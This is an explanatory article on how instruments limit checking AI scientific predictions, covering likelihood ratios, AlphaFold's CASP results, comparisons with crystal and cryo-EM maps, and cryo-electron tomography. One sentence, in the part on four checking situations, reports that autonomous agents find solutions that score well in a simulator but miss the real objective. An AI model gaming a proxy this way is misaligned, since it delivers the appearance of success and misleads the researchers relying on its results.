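# How new measurement instruments change what AI scientific claims can be checked against

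## What does it take to check an AI prediction against a measurement?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make many scientific predictions. They predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold does, and the arrangements of atoms that might form stable new materials. They also propose how a disease might arise or a drug might work. Checking such a prediction requires comparing it with a measurement, and the comparison can only be as good as the available instruments. Some predictions can be checked as soon as they appear, but for others a suitable instrument becomes available only years later.

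The wait for measurements matters more as predictions become easier to produce. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that a model can produce a detailed answer in seconds, while the measurements to support it may take weeks. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the cost of generating a hypothesis to approach zero, while the cost of physically testing one stays roughly the same unless somebody invests heavily in laboratories. Without that investment, automating ideas would just move the backlog to the laboratory. In one of their examples, programs can predict millions of crystal structures, but each still needs computationally intensive calculation, and then a chemist or a robot has to make the material and examine it.

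### The vocabulary, from a weather forecast

"It will be 20 °C in Oslo at noon tomorrow" is a prediction, a definite statement about a result the forecaster does not have yet. The thermometer is the instrument, which here means any apparatus or laboratory test that turns a sample into data, including robotic tests that measure thousands of samples at once. The noon reading is the ground truth, the measured result used to score the prediction. Despite its name, the ground truth can be wrong. For example, a thermometer in direct sunlight reads high, so a correct forecast counts as a miss.

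Resolution is the smallest detail an instrument can separate. A thermometer marked in whole degrees cannot show whether a forecast of 20.2 degrees was more accurate than one of 20.4. Distances within molecules are measured in ångströms, or ten-billionths of a metre. Neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein sit about 1.5 ångströms apart, so an image with a resolution of 8 ångströms shows the outline of the molecule but not its atoms. Throughput is the number of samples or claims a method can test in a given time. A network of a thousand weather stations can check forecasts for a thousand towns in the time one thermometer takes to check the forecast for one.

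A proxy is a quantity that scientists measure in place of the one a claim is about. Thermometers didn't exist in the year 1200, so climate scientists who study medieval summer temperatures measure the widths of tree rings. Drug research also depends heavily on proxies. A laboratory can find out fairly quickly whether a molecule binds to a protein, but the claim people care about is usually that patients get better.

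In a blind test, the predictor commits to an answer before learning the measured one, as the forecaster does by publishing the evening before. This is harder to guarantee with AI, because a model may have learned the answer from its training data without anyone intending it. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) compares such leakage to stocking a pond before fishing in it, because a big catch is then no longer evidence of skill.

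When a prediction and a measurement disagree, either may be wrong. Sociologists of science call one version of this problem the experimenter's regress. Researchers can't tell whether an experiment worked without knowing the right result, which they can learn only from an experiment that worked. *AI-Augmented Science and the New Institutional Scarcities* (2026) concludes from this that checking is strongest for self-contained computational claims and weakens as a claim depends more on laboratory skill or interpretation.

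### Four situations

With the instruments of a given year, a claim is in one of four situations.

People can check an AI prediction now if an instrument with enough resolution exists and can give an answer soon and at an affordable price. Tomašev and colleagues describe automated chemical and biological laboratories that offer experiments almost as a programmable service, so an AI system can propose something, get a result and propose again.

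People can check some predictions only slowly or at high cost. A new drug may need a decade of staged trials. Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one to market, and a trend in which the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years. Testing a claim that a crop resists drought takes one or more growing seasons in several climates, and more computing can't shorten a season. In materials research, *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) points to long fabrication cycles and specialised equipment, which also make it hard for another laboratory to repeat the work.

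In other cases people can measure only a proxy, as with the medieval summers. In medicine, for example, old patient records show which treatments went together with which outcomes under past conditions, but without further assumptions they cannot show what a treatment caused. People also often use simulations in place of measurements, though a simulation measures nothing. Tomašev and colleagues would use simulations to filter ideas but not to replace experiments, partly because autonomous agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator but miss the real objective.

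A claim that takes a lot of effort to check may end up being judged by a proxy. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* describes how a research community adopts easier proxies to keep working, careers come to depend on them, and people then work to improve their results on the proxies. Readers therefore need to know what an experiment measured to interpret the phrase "experimentally validated".

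Finally, there may be no instrument that can check the claim. In 1543 Copernicus proposed that the Earth circles the Sun. If it does, nearby stars must appear to shift against distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax, but astronomers could not measure this shift for almost three centuries. Tycho Brahe looked for it later in the 16th century with instruments that were twenty times too coarse, according to *The History of Astrometry* (Perryman, 2012). He saw no shift, calculated how far away the stars would have to be if the Earth moved, found the distance absurd, and concluded that the Earth stood still. Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel tried to measure the parallax of the star 61 Cygni as early as 1812 but had to wait for a better telescope (Reid and Menten, 2020, *The First Stellar Parallaxes Revisited*). In 1838 he published a value of 0.314 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3600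 of a degree). The modern value is 0.286, and Reid and Menten attribute the excess to temperature effects larger than Bessel expected.

Mathematical proofs don't need to be checked against measurements. With a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, a computer can test each step of an argument against the rules of logic. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a 17-million-line proof of that 1859 conjecture one day after its release. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number.

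### How a new instrument moves a claim

Bessel's telescope helped by finer resolution, and that is the kind of progress people usually have in mind. There are three other kinds.

Higher throughput can also make a claim checkable. Testing a claim about a rare genetic variant might require sequencing thousands of human genomes, which was once unaffordable but is now ordinary because the price per genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude.

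An instrument can also pick up a new kind of signal. For most of history, astronomers recorded where stars were and how bright they looked. Spectroscopy, which spreads starlight into its colours, let them find out what stars are made of, something they could not have learned by measuring positions more precisely.

The last way a new instrument can help is by measuring in a new setting. Turbulence in the air blurs star positions by about one second of arc, and beyond a certain size, a bigger telescope on the ground does not reduce the blur. Satellites avoid it, and Perryman gives their accuracy as a thousandth of a second of arc. In biology, the most important setting is the inside of a cell. Many methods for finding a protein's shape require purified molecules, but cryo-electron tomography can show molecules where they normally work. It tilts a frozen sample in an electron microscope to build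 up a three-dimensional image.

A new instrument may make a check possible but slow. Bessel managed to measure stellar parallax, but he needed a year and around a hundred measurements against each of two reference stars to get one distance. Satellites made such measurements routine much later. Sometimes a different effect can test the same claim. James Bradley failed to find parallax in the 1720s but noticed another yearly shift in star positions, caused by the Earth's own speed combining with the speed of light. His 1729 announcement was the first direct proof that the Earth moves, more than a century before Bessel's measurement. People waiting for an instrument would do well to ask whether their theory has another consequence that existing instruments can test.

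### How much a pass is worth

Suppose a prediction does get its test, and passes. How much more should anyone believe it? That depends on the test's discriminating power, which is how much more often it passes true claims than false ones. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = (share of true claims that pass) ÷ (share of false claims that pass)

Doctors use the same number for diagnostic tests. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains that it is how many times more likely a result is in people who have the disease than in people who do not.

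A confirmed prediction is more likely to be true if the test passes fewer false predictions and just as many true ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 predictions are true, and a test passes 95% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. It passes 285 true predictions and 140 false ones, so 67% of the passes are true. If a better instrument still passes 95% of the true predictions but only 2% of the false ones, the same set yields 285 true passes and 14 false ones, and 95% of the passes are true.

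Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives the rule in its simplest form: the odds after a test are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 300 to 700, or 0.43. The first test has a ratio of 4.75 and lifts them to about 2, meaning two true passes for every false one. The better instrument has a ratio of 47.5 and lifts them to about 20. Two other ways of improving the first test make a useful comparison:

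| Test | True passes (of 300) | False passes (of 700) | Share of passes that are true | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 285 | 140 | 67% | 4.75 |
| Original test, but it passes every true claim | 300 | 140 | 68% | 5 |
| Original test run twice, with independent errors; a claim must pass both | 271 | 28 | 91% | 22.6 |
| Better instrument | 285 | 14 | 95% | 47.5 |

Kamitani and Shirakawa's central point is that a test's usefulness depends almost entirely on how often it passes false claims. A decent test already passes nearly all true claims, so getting it to pass the last few hardly helps.

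Running the old test twice comes close to matching the new instrument, but only if the two runs' errors are independent. If an impurity in the sample caused the first false pass, it will probably cause the second as well, and the repeat adds little. Checking the prediction then requires an instrument that works on a different principle, or at least a different sample.

The discriminating power of a test depends on the question people ask of the data as well as on the instrument. Kamitani and Shirakawa illustrate this with programs that take a scan of someone's brain activity and reconstruct the picture the person was looking at. If the question is whether the reconstruction looks realistic, genuine ones might pass 95% of the time and spurious ones 90%, since the image generator makes nearly everything look realistic. The ratio is 1.06, so a pass is almost no evidence that a reconstruction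 is genuine. If the question is whether the reconstruction picks out the right picture from among 100, the rates might be 90% and 1%, a ratio of 90. These percentages are illustrative, but the scanner and the output are the same in both tests. Tycho's search for parallax had no discriminating power, because with his instruments he would have seen no shift whether or not the Earth moved.

The chance that a positive result is correct depends on how many of the claims being tested are true, as well as on the test. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. When 1% of the essays are AI-written, only about 16% of its flags are correct, compared with 95% when half are. In science, the share of true claims can be much lower than 1%. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, imagines a search through 100,000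 genetic variants, of which about ten really affect the risk of schizophrenia. A study that detects 60% of real effects and wrongly flags 5% of the other variants is 12 times as likely to flag a real effect as a variant without one, but only about 12 in 10,000 of its positive findings are true. Users of an AI system that proposes many unlikely hypotheses face much the same problem. Sloppy analysis also lowers that ratio. If researchers use the same apparatus but report as positive a tenth of the results that should have come out negative, the number of true findings per 10,000 positives falls from 12 to 4.4.

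*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that critics have called Ioannidis's assumptions pessimistic. His model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false, which suits a question like whether a gene affects a disease. The model works less well for a predicted protein shape, which can be right to within one ångström in one region and off by ten in another. To use the ratio for protein shapes, people first have to agree how large an error they will tolerate. A more precise instrument lets them tolerate less, so a prediction that passed the old test can fail the new one.

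The example also assumed the 20% and the 2%. In practice, somebody has to measure them by running the test on cases where the claim is known to be false and counting the passes, as Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend. Such cases may be scarce for the first instrument of its kind. Bessel had no reliable stellar distance to compare with his own, and he noted that his two reference stars gave different parallaxes, 0.369 and 0.260. According to Perryman, other astronomers were convinced because the star's shifts through the year matched the pattern that the Earth's orbit should produce. A star with no parallax would have been unlikely to match that pattern by chance.

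## What were AlphaFold's predictions checked against?

A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from the gene, but measuring the shape by experiment may take months for one protein. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. Since 2022 its public database has covered more than 200 million proteins, and laboratories have measured the shapes of well under one percent of them. Trust in the remaining predictions depends on how closely AlphaFold matched the shapes that have been measured.

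### What AlphaFold puts out

AlphaFold 2 first aligns a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The program then calculates where the atoms sit and gives each residue (an amino acid in the chain) a confidence score between 0 and 100, called the pLDDT. Liebschner (2026), in *Using Predicted models in Phenix (cryo-EM)*, shows an example in which the first hundred residues have many known relatives and the prediction for them is confident and accurate. The next twenty residues have few known relatives, and the prediction for them has low confidence and is inaccurate.

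pLDDT stands for "predicted local distance difference test". The test compares the distances between a residue and its neighbours in the predicted structure with the same distances in an experimentally measured one, and counts how many agree to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å). AlphaFold has no measured structure to compare with, so it estimates the score the test would give. A pLDDT of 92 is therefore an estimated test score, not a 92% chance that the residue is in the right place.

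The score also covers only the structure near each residue. Many proteins consist of two or more compact parts, called domains, and two domains can both score above 90 even when the predicted angle between them is little better than a guess. AlphaFold gives a separate estimate, the predicted aligned error, of how far off the relative position of each pair of residues may be.

### A test with unpublished answers

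AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive where laboratories have deposited protein structures since the 1970s. Comparing its predictions with old entries would therefore not be a blind test.

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, avoids the problem. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked laboratories for unpublished structures that they have just solved or are about to solve. Predictors receive the sequence and, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, have three weeks to return a structure. Independent assessors then score the predictions without knowing who sent them. The targets are also harder, on average, than new entries in the PDB.

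CASP's main score is the GDT_TS, or global distance test total score, which McCoy, Sammito and Read (2022) define in *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*. An assessor lays the predicted chain over the measured one and looks at a single carbon atom in each residue, the alpha carbon, which belongs to the chain's backbone. The score is the average of four percentages:

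GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of alpha carbons that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their measured positions. Suppose a protein has 100 residues, of which 70 are within 1 Å, 90 within 2 Å, 98 within 4 Å and all 100 within 8 Å. Its score is (70 + 90 + 98 + 100) ÷ 4, or 89.5.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 averaged a score of 88 over 96 targets, which *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* equates to a backbone error of about 1.5 Å. Structural biologists treat a score above 90 as close to experimental quality. *AlphaFold two years on*, a review from DeepMind (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), reports that predictions had rarely reached that level before and that AlphaFold 2 reached it on most targets. AlphaFold 2 sometimes beat its competitors by a wide margin, as on one DNA-binding domain where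 it scored 96 and the runner-up 61 (Alexander, Lepore and colleagues, 2021, *Target highlights in CASP14*). In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who belonged to the assessment team, called AlphaFold 2's models "often essentially indistinguishable" from experimental structures.

CASP has run three more rounds since then. In 2022 the big gains were in predicting complexes, where several chains fit together. AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins bind DNA, RNA and small molecules, appeared as a web server just as the 2024 round began. That round's organisers found it a modest improvement on AlphaFold 2 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*). Scores for single proteins hardly changed between 2022 and 2024. They had little room to improve, since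 at least one entry had the right overall fold for every target, according to *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

Predictions in other categories were less accurate in 2024. For complexes, the best entry for each target typically scored only about 0.8 out of 1 on the contacts between chains. RNA predictions were poor unless the PDB already contained a related structure.

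The results of the 2026 round came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin took first place in several categories, including single proteins and complexes of antibodies with their targets. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and chooses among their structures.

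A team can finish first by beating its rivals even if its predictions don't match the measured structures. Scores from 2026 will also be hard to compare with those from 2020, because the organisers sought harder problems. CASP (2026) described the 2024 results as a "performance plateau" and shifted its focus to areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded. In its call for targets, CASP told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 could predict well was probably too easy. DeepMind seems to have drawn a similar conclusion about the original problem. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reported in August 2026 that AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task.

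### Did the answers need a new instrument?

AlphaFold arrived a few years after electron microscopes improved dramatically, but its predictions for single proteins could have been checked without that improvement.

Researchers could already check AlphaFold's predictions using X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers crystallize a protein, so that vast numbers of copies line up in a regular pattern, and send X-rays through the crystal. They use the way the X-rays scatter to calculate a density map, a three-dimensional picture of where the protein's matter is, and fit atoms into it. They solved the first protein structures this way in the 1950s, and most of the structures used to train AlphaFold also came from crystals.

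Cryo-EM doesn't need a crystal. Microscopists freeze purified molecules in a thin layer of ice, photograph many thousands of copies, and average the images. For a long time, most of the resulting maps showed only the outline of a protein, because the cameras blurred the picture by converting electrons into light before recording them and were too slow to follow small movements of the sample under the beam.

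Direct electron detectors, which came into use around 2013, record many frames a second, so software can align them and remove much of the blur. In 2013 a group in San Francisco used one to reach a resolution of 3.4 Å on the membrane protein TRPV1. Resolutions better than 3.5 Å are now fairly common, according to Kovalevskiy and colleagues. The improvement mattered most for large complexes and membrane proteins, which are often hard to crystallise.

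CASP's target lists show how much the checking depended on the new detectors. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), the third method in the table, uses magnetic fields and radio waves to study proteins in solution.

| Method behind the measured structure | 2020 round | 2024 round |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray crystallography | 47 | 48 |
| Cryo-EM | 7 | 49 |
| NMR | 3 | 2 |
| Other data, without atom positions | 0 | 2 |
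| Total | 57 | 101 |

In 2020, crystallography supplied 82% of the experimental structures used to check predictions, and cryo-EM supplied 12%. Without the seven cryo-EM structures, the assessors would almost certainly have reached the same conclusion about single proteins. The organisers had to cancel eight further targets because laboratories, working at their ordinary pace, did not solve the structures in time. AlphaFold itself was possible only after laboratories had deposited decades of structures for it to learn from.

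By 2024, cryo-EM's share of the experimental structures used to check predictions had risen to almost half. Part of that rise came from the organisers adding RNA and other categories to the contest. But cryo-EM also made it possible to check a different kind of claim, about how the parts of a large structure fit together.

*Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025) describes the main part of the tail fibre of phage T5, a virus that infects bacteria, as a rigid rod 500 Å long with six domains. Only the last domain had a known structure before the cryo-EM work. Thirty groups predicted a straight rod. Another 33 predicted the single domains well but folded the rod into a ball, which put their models 77 to 136 Å off overall. Crystals of the separate domains would have had very little discriminating power for the shape of the whole fibre, because most of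 the predictions in both groups would have matched them.

Cryo-EM exposed a smaller error in the 2020 round, in a protein that the chickenpox virus uses to fuse with cells. The best model from an automatic server scored 90 on the whole protein, but it was off by 5 Å and 3 Å in two stretches where an antibody attaches. Those stretches would have mattered most to someone designing a treatment. No group placed the antibody correctly in the complex.

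Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that predictions were as accurate for membrane proteins as for other proteins, although the last three rounds together contained only 15 membrane protein cases. Many people had expected membrane proteins to be more of a problem.

A mismatch with a cryo-EM structure is often weaker evidence against a prediction than a mismatch with a crystal structure, because cryo-EM structures are often less detailed. Among the 2020 targets that Alexander, Lepore and colleagues describe, the cryo-EM structures had resolutions between 2.8 and 3.7 Å and the crystal structures between 1.25 and 2.4 Å. Predictions agreed better with crystal structures than with cryo-EM structures in 2024, but Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because laboratories use cryo-EM for larger and more complex proteins, which are harder to predict.

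### The model and the map

The structures that laboratories deposit in the PDB are models, or lists of atom positions. A person or a program has fitted those atoms into a density map, and the fit can contain mistakes. CASP's main score compares a predicted model with an experimental model. Terwilliger and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, also compared predictions with the density maps for 102 crystal structures.

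Kovalevskiy and colleagues trace the material to a benchmark set of 215 recent crystal structures. The laboratories had used extra experiments to solve them, probably because no structure already in the archive was similar enough to help. The proteins were therefore a difficult test for AlphaFold. But the maps came from an automated procedure that started with AlphaFold's own predictions and refined them against the X-ray data. If any trace of the starting model remained in a map, it would have made AlphaFold look more accurate.

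Researchers compare a model with a map by calculating the density that the model's atoms would produce and correlating it, point by point, with the map's density. A perfect match gives a correlation of 1, and no relation gives 0. The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.56 for AlphaFold's predictions.

That gap is large given that the typical prediction differed from the deposited model by only 1.0 Å. But 1 Å is about two-thirds of the distance between neighbouring atoms, so an atom misplaced by that much lies largely outside its own patch of density. A small error in the backbone can therefore greatly weaken the match with a sharp map.

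Terwilliger and colleagues found both large-scale and local errors. Some predictions were distorted as a whole, with each residue placed correctly relative to its neighbours but the error building up along the protein. Others had the right domains in the wrong orientation. Locally, the backbone sometimes took a different path, or a side chain (the part of an amino acid that sticks out from the backbone) pointed the wrong way. About 20% of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the map, and 7% were incompatible with it.

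Errors were much more common where AlphaFold's confidence was low:

| pLDDT | Median error | Residues off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

A user can learn a lot from the confidence score, but a high score doesn't guarantee accuracy. In a protein of 300 residues that all score above 90, one would expect about 30 to be off by more than 2 Å. These errors won't be spread evenly. Some very confident predictions matched the map almost perfectly, while others were distorted or wrong.

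Whether these errors are large depends on how closely two experiments agree. The same protein can often form crystals with different arrangements, each of which presses on the molecule differently. Terwilliger and colleagues used the differences between pairs of such crystals as a baseline. The median difference within pairs and the share of residues differing by more than 2 Å were both about half the corresponding figures for AlphaFold's very confident predictions. Within pairs, 6% of side chains were substantially different and 2% were incompatible. So pressure from the crystal can explain some of the disagreement between AlphaFold and experiment, but not most of it.

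Two crystal forms typically differ by only about 0.3 Å when compared residue by residue, so the 0.6 Å in the top row of the table does not show that confident predictions are as good as a second crystal. Kovalevskiy and colleagues also give 0.6 Å as the median difference between two crystal forms, but they calculate it over whole structures, by a method in which a few large differences count heavily.

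Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise CASP, are more favourable and think that for most single proteins, agreement is now probably as high as experimental uncertainty allows. They base this mainly on scores having stopped rising, and they found the same levelling-off when they counted how many targets came within various error limits.

Much of the difference comes from the choice of comparison. The strictest limit in GDT_TS is 1 Å, so errors of 0.3 Å and 0.6 Å both get full marks, and the score ignores side chains. CASP's figures also use the best entry from any group for each target, whereas a biologist who downloads a prediction gets whatever AlphaFold produced. When most groups fail to predict how two domains sit relative to each other, the assessors score the domains separately, so errors in their relative orientation don't count. Separate scoring affected only a minority of the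 2024 targets, since 42 of the 54 scored units were complete proteins.

A biologist who wants to know which family a protein belongs to can rely on the CASP assessment, but someone fitting a drug into a protein's pocket needs the side chains to be right. In Berkeley Lab's *When is AI alone adequate for answering scientific questions?*, Paul Adams, who worked with Terwilliger on the comparison, similarly considers AlphaFold's models very useful for broad comparisons between proteins but sees "no substitute for experimental data" in drug design.

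### Could the prediction be right and the deposited structure wrong?

Some of the disagreement between predictions and experimental structures could come from errors in the experiments. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the 2024 targets with the poorest agreement tended to be structures that broke more of the known rules of protein chemistry, for instance with atoms too close together. Agreement was also better for structures with finer resolution. If all the error were in the predictions, the quality of the experiment should matter less, although difficult proteins may be hard both to measure and to predict. In the same round, the cryo-EM assessor compared models with the maps and suggested improvements to three of the experimental structures.

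The evidence is strongest for NMR, which usually gives a less precise structure than crystallography. Kovalevskiy and colleagues cite a comparison by Fowler and Williamson, who checked structures of 904 human proteins against the underlying NMR data. AlphaFold's model scored significantly better in 30% of cases and the deposited structure in 2%. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* reports that researchers used AlphaFold's blind prediction of one target in the 2020 CASP round to reanalyse the NMR data, and that the revised structure also scored better on other quality measures. For another target, a protein that moves a great deal, the laboratory's structure fitted the data better than AlphaFold's.

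Such cases do not show that the deposited structures are to blame whenever AlphaFold disagrees with them. Terwilliger and colleagues found that AlphaFold's predictions matched the density maps much worse, on average, than the deposited models did. If the deposited models had been the main source of error, the predictions should have matched the maps better.

That answer holds for crystals with good data, but it doesn't settle the question for blurry cryo-EM maps or sparse NMR measurements, where the person building the model had to guess more. In one deposited cryo-EM structure, researchers found that part of the sequence appeared to be shifted along the chain, with residues placed in their neighbours' positions. A model rebuilt with AlphaFold's guidance agreed well with the map, but a structure corrected this way can no longer serve as an independent test of AlphaFold.

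The PDB is thus a ground truth of uneven quality. When a prediction and an entry disagree, it is useful to check the entry's resolution and the map or NMR data behind it before favoring either.

### What the crystal leaves out

An AlphaFold 2 prediction can match a crystal structure very well and still be wrong about the protein as it works in the body, because both can leave out the same things. AlphaFold 2 predicts only the protein chain, without its surroundings, the ions and small molecules that bind to it (ligands), or the chemical groups that cells attach to it. Many crystals also lack some of these. For example, laboratories often produce human proteins in bacteria, which do not attach the sugars that human cells would.

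AlphaFold 3 can include many ligands in its predictions, but checking their positions requires crystals that contain them. Pharmaceutical companies have such crystals and often keep them private. For the 2024 round, Roche and Idorsia provided data on 228 complexes of proteins with small molecules, so the check relied on sharing existing measurements rather than on a new instrument. AlphaFold 3, which the organisers ran for comparison, placed the molecules more accurately than any of the competing groups. Kryshtafovych and colleagues add that predictions in this category often fell short of experimental accuracy, even though the proteins were well-known drug targets and the PDB already held related complexes.

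Sometimes a laboratory measures something that doesn't occur in nature. One 2024 target was a piece of a viral protein that the laboratory had cut from a longer chain. In the experimental structure, the loose end folded back and joined a neighbouring sheet, while most groups predicted an extended helix. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the cut made the end fold back, and that current prediction methods are insensitive to such cuts. If so, those groups' predictions may have been close to the natural protein even though they didn't match the sample.

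Crystals also can't be used to check parts of a protein that have no fixed shape, because the density of those parts smears out until nothing is visible. AlphaFold often draws such parts as wide, loose coils with a very low pLDDT. Terwilliger and Williams (2024), in *Using AlphaFold predictions for structure determination*, call them "barbed wire" and advise users to treat them as places where AlphaFold has made no prediction. The bottom row of the error table excludes these regions because it can only include residues that were visible in the crystal.

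Finally, proteins in a crystal are packed together in artificial conditions, and biologists have long debated how well crystals represent a living cell. One partial check uses chemicals that link amino acids lying close to each other inside the cell. Researchers then break up the protein and identify the linked pairs. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that in human cells, 92% of the links within single chains were consistent with AlphaFold's confident models of proteins that had no experimental structure, compared with 89% to 99% for experimental structures. Such a link can span a few tens of ångströms, so the method can detect a badly misplaced domain but not a side chain that points the wrong way. Biologists need cryo-electron tomography to see a protein's shape directly inside a cell.

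## What can cryo-electron tomography check that earlier instruments could not?

Experiments on purified protein can show that two proteins bind each other in a test tube, but not that they do so in a cell, where thousands of other molecules surround them.

With cryo-electron tomography (cryo-ET), biologists can examine cells that were alive until they were frozen. They can check whether a complex exists in the cell, what share of its copies are in each state, how its parts fit together, and where in the cell it is.

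### From a living cell to a density map

In *Toward community-driven visual proteomics with large-scale cryo-electron tomography of Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, Kelley, Khavnekar and colleagues (2026) used cryo-ET to build an open collection of 1,829 tomograms, or three-dimensional images, of a single-celled green alga. Their figures show roughly how much work each step takes.

Microscopists first let cells settle on a small metal grid, then plunge it into liquid ethane or a similar coolant at around −190 °C. The water in the cells has to solidify fast enough to form a glass, because ice crystals would damage the cell's structures and spoil the image. The middle of a large clump cools too slowly for this, so Kelley and colleagues chose grids with single cells or clusters of up to three.

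Electrons can pass through only a few hundred nanometres of frozen cell (a nanometre is 10 Å), and the alga is many times thicker. Researchers therefore next use a beam of ions to cut away the material above and below a thin slice, or lamella. Kelley and colleagues aimed for slices 150 to 200 nanometres thick. With xenon ions, each slice took about 23 minutes.

An electron microscope picture of the slice is a projection, so everything between the top and bottom surfaces overlaps. The microscope takes a series of these pictures, tilting the slice a few degrees between pictures. Software then computes a three-dimensional image that would produce all of the projections, much as a hospital CT scanner does. Kelley and colleagues recorded 2,991 tilt series in 42 overnight sessions and discarded more than a third of them, mainly because some cells had not frozen into glassy ice.

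The tomogram contains the molecules, but it is too noisy to show most of them clearly. To find copies of one molecule, researchers use template matching. They give the software a known shape, such as a crystal structure or an AlphaFold prediction, and it compares that shape with every position in the tomogram, in many orientations. Positions where the shape matches unusually well become candidates.

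In the last step, called subtomogram averaging, the software cuts out a small box around each candidate, turns all the boxes to the same orientation and averages them. Averaging reduces random noise by a factor equal to the square root of the number of copies, so 10,000 copies reduce it about a hundredfold. Researchers usually also sort the boxes into classes to discard false candidates and separate molecules in different states.

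The result is a density map. *Cryo-EM* (2026), a review of the field, gives rough thresholds for what such a map can show: a protein's coiled stretches, called helices, at about 7 Å, most side chains at 3 Å, and water molecules at 2 Å. Software can also place the averaged structure back into the tomogram wherever it found a copy, which shows where the copies were and what lay next to them.

### Damage, missing angles and small molecules

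Electrons break chemical bonds as they pass through the sample, so only a limited number can pass through a molecule before its details are lost. Cryo-EM of purified protein can use all of these electrons for a single view, while cryo-ET has to divide them among all the tilted views.

Mosalaganti, Obarska-Kosinska and colleagues used both methods in *AI-based structure prediction empowers integrative structural analysis of human nuclear pores* (2022). They used 50 electrons per square ångström for one view of a purified protein. Their tilt series of cells used 120 to 150 in total, or about four for each of roughly 34 views.

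The ion beam also damages the sample. Kelley and colleagues averaged ribosomes at different depths and found signs of damage up to 30 nanometres from the cut surface. Since the beam cuts both faces, damage could affect up to 60 nanometres of a typical 157-nanometre slice. Thicker slices have more undamaged material in the middle, but the signal weakens above about 225 nanometres.

The second limit comes from the shape of the slice. At a tilt of 60 degrees, electrons cross twice as much material as when the slice is flat, and they cross even more at steeper tilts. Mosalaganti and colleagues tilted their slices of cells from −50 to +50 degrees, which covers only 100 of the 180 degrees needed for a complete image. The missing angles, which microscopists call the missing wedge, make objects in the tomogram look stretched along the direction of the beam.

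Averaging can fill the gap if the copies lie in different orientations, because one copy supplies views that another lacks. It can't help with a structure that appears only once. It also works less well when the software finds some orientations more easily than others, as Kelley and colleagues found with nucleosomes, which are segments of DNA wound around a protein core.

Finally, a molecule has to be large or abundant, preferably both. Small molecules give little signal, and a cell is so crowded that a template for a small, roundish protein will match many other things. In most of Kelley and colleagues' cases, about 20,000 copies were enough for a resolution better than 10 Å. They tested the dataset on seven complexes. The table gives their masses in kilodaltons (kDa). An amino acid averages about 0.11 kDa, so a 50 kDa protein has roughly 450 amino acids.

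| Complex | What it does | Mass | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | Makes proteins | Over 3,000 kDa | 4.0 Å |
| Microtubule | Supports the cell | Long filament | 4.7 Å |
| ATP synthase, in pairs | Makes ATP, which carries energy | 1,300 kDa | 5.2 Å (stalk), 8.5 Å (head) |
| Rubisco | Captures carbon dioxide | 520 kDa | 7.5 Å |
| Clathrin | Coats transport vesicles | Large lattice | 8.7 Å |
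| Nucleosome | Packs DNA | 200 kDa | 9.6 Å |
| Photosystem II | Captures light | 600 kDa | 19 Å |

More copies improve the resolution, but with diminishing returns. About 6,000 ribosomes gave a resolution of 5.5 Å, and it took 140,000 to reach 4.0 Å, close to the limit set by the pixel size. With finer pixels, other laboratories have approached 2 Å for ribosomes in human cells, according to *Cryo-EM*.

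Photosystem II was poorly resolved for its size because most of it lies inside a membrane, whose signal obscures it. Template matching failed to locate it, so Kelley and colleagues trained a neural network to find it. At a resolution of 19 Å, they could confirm only that its overall shape agreed with structures of the purified complex.

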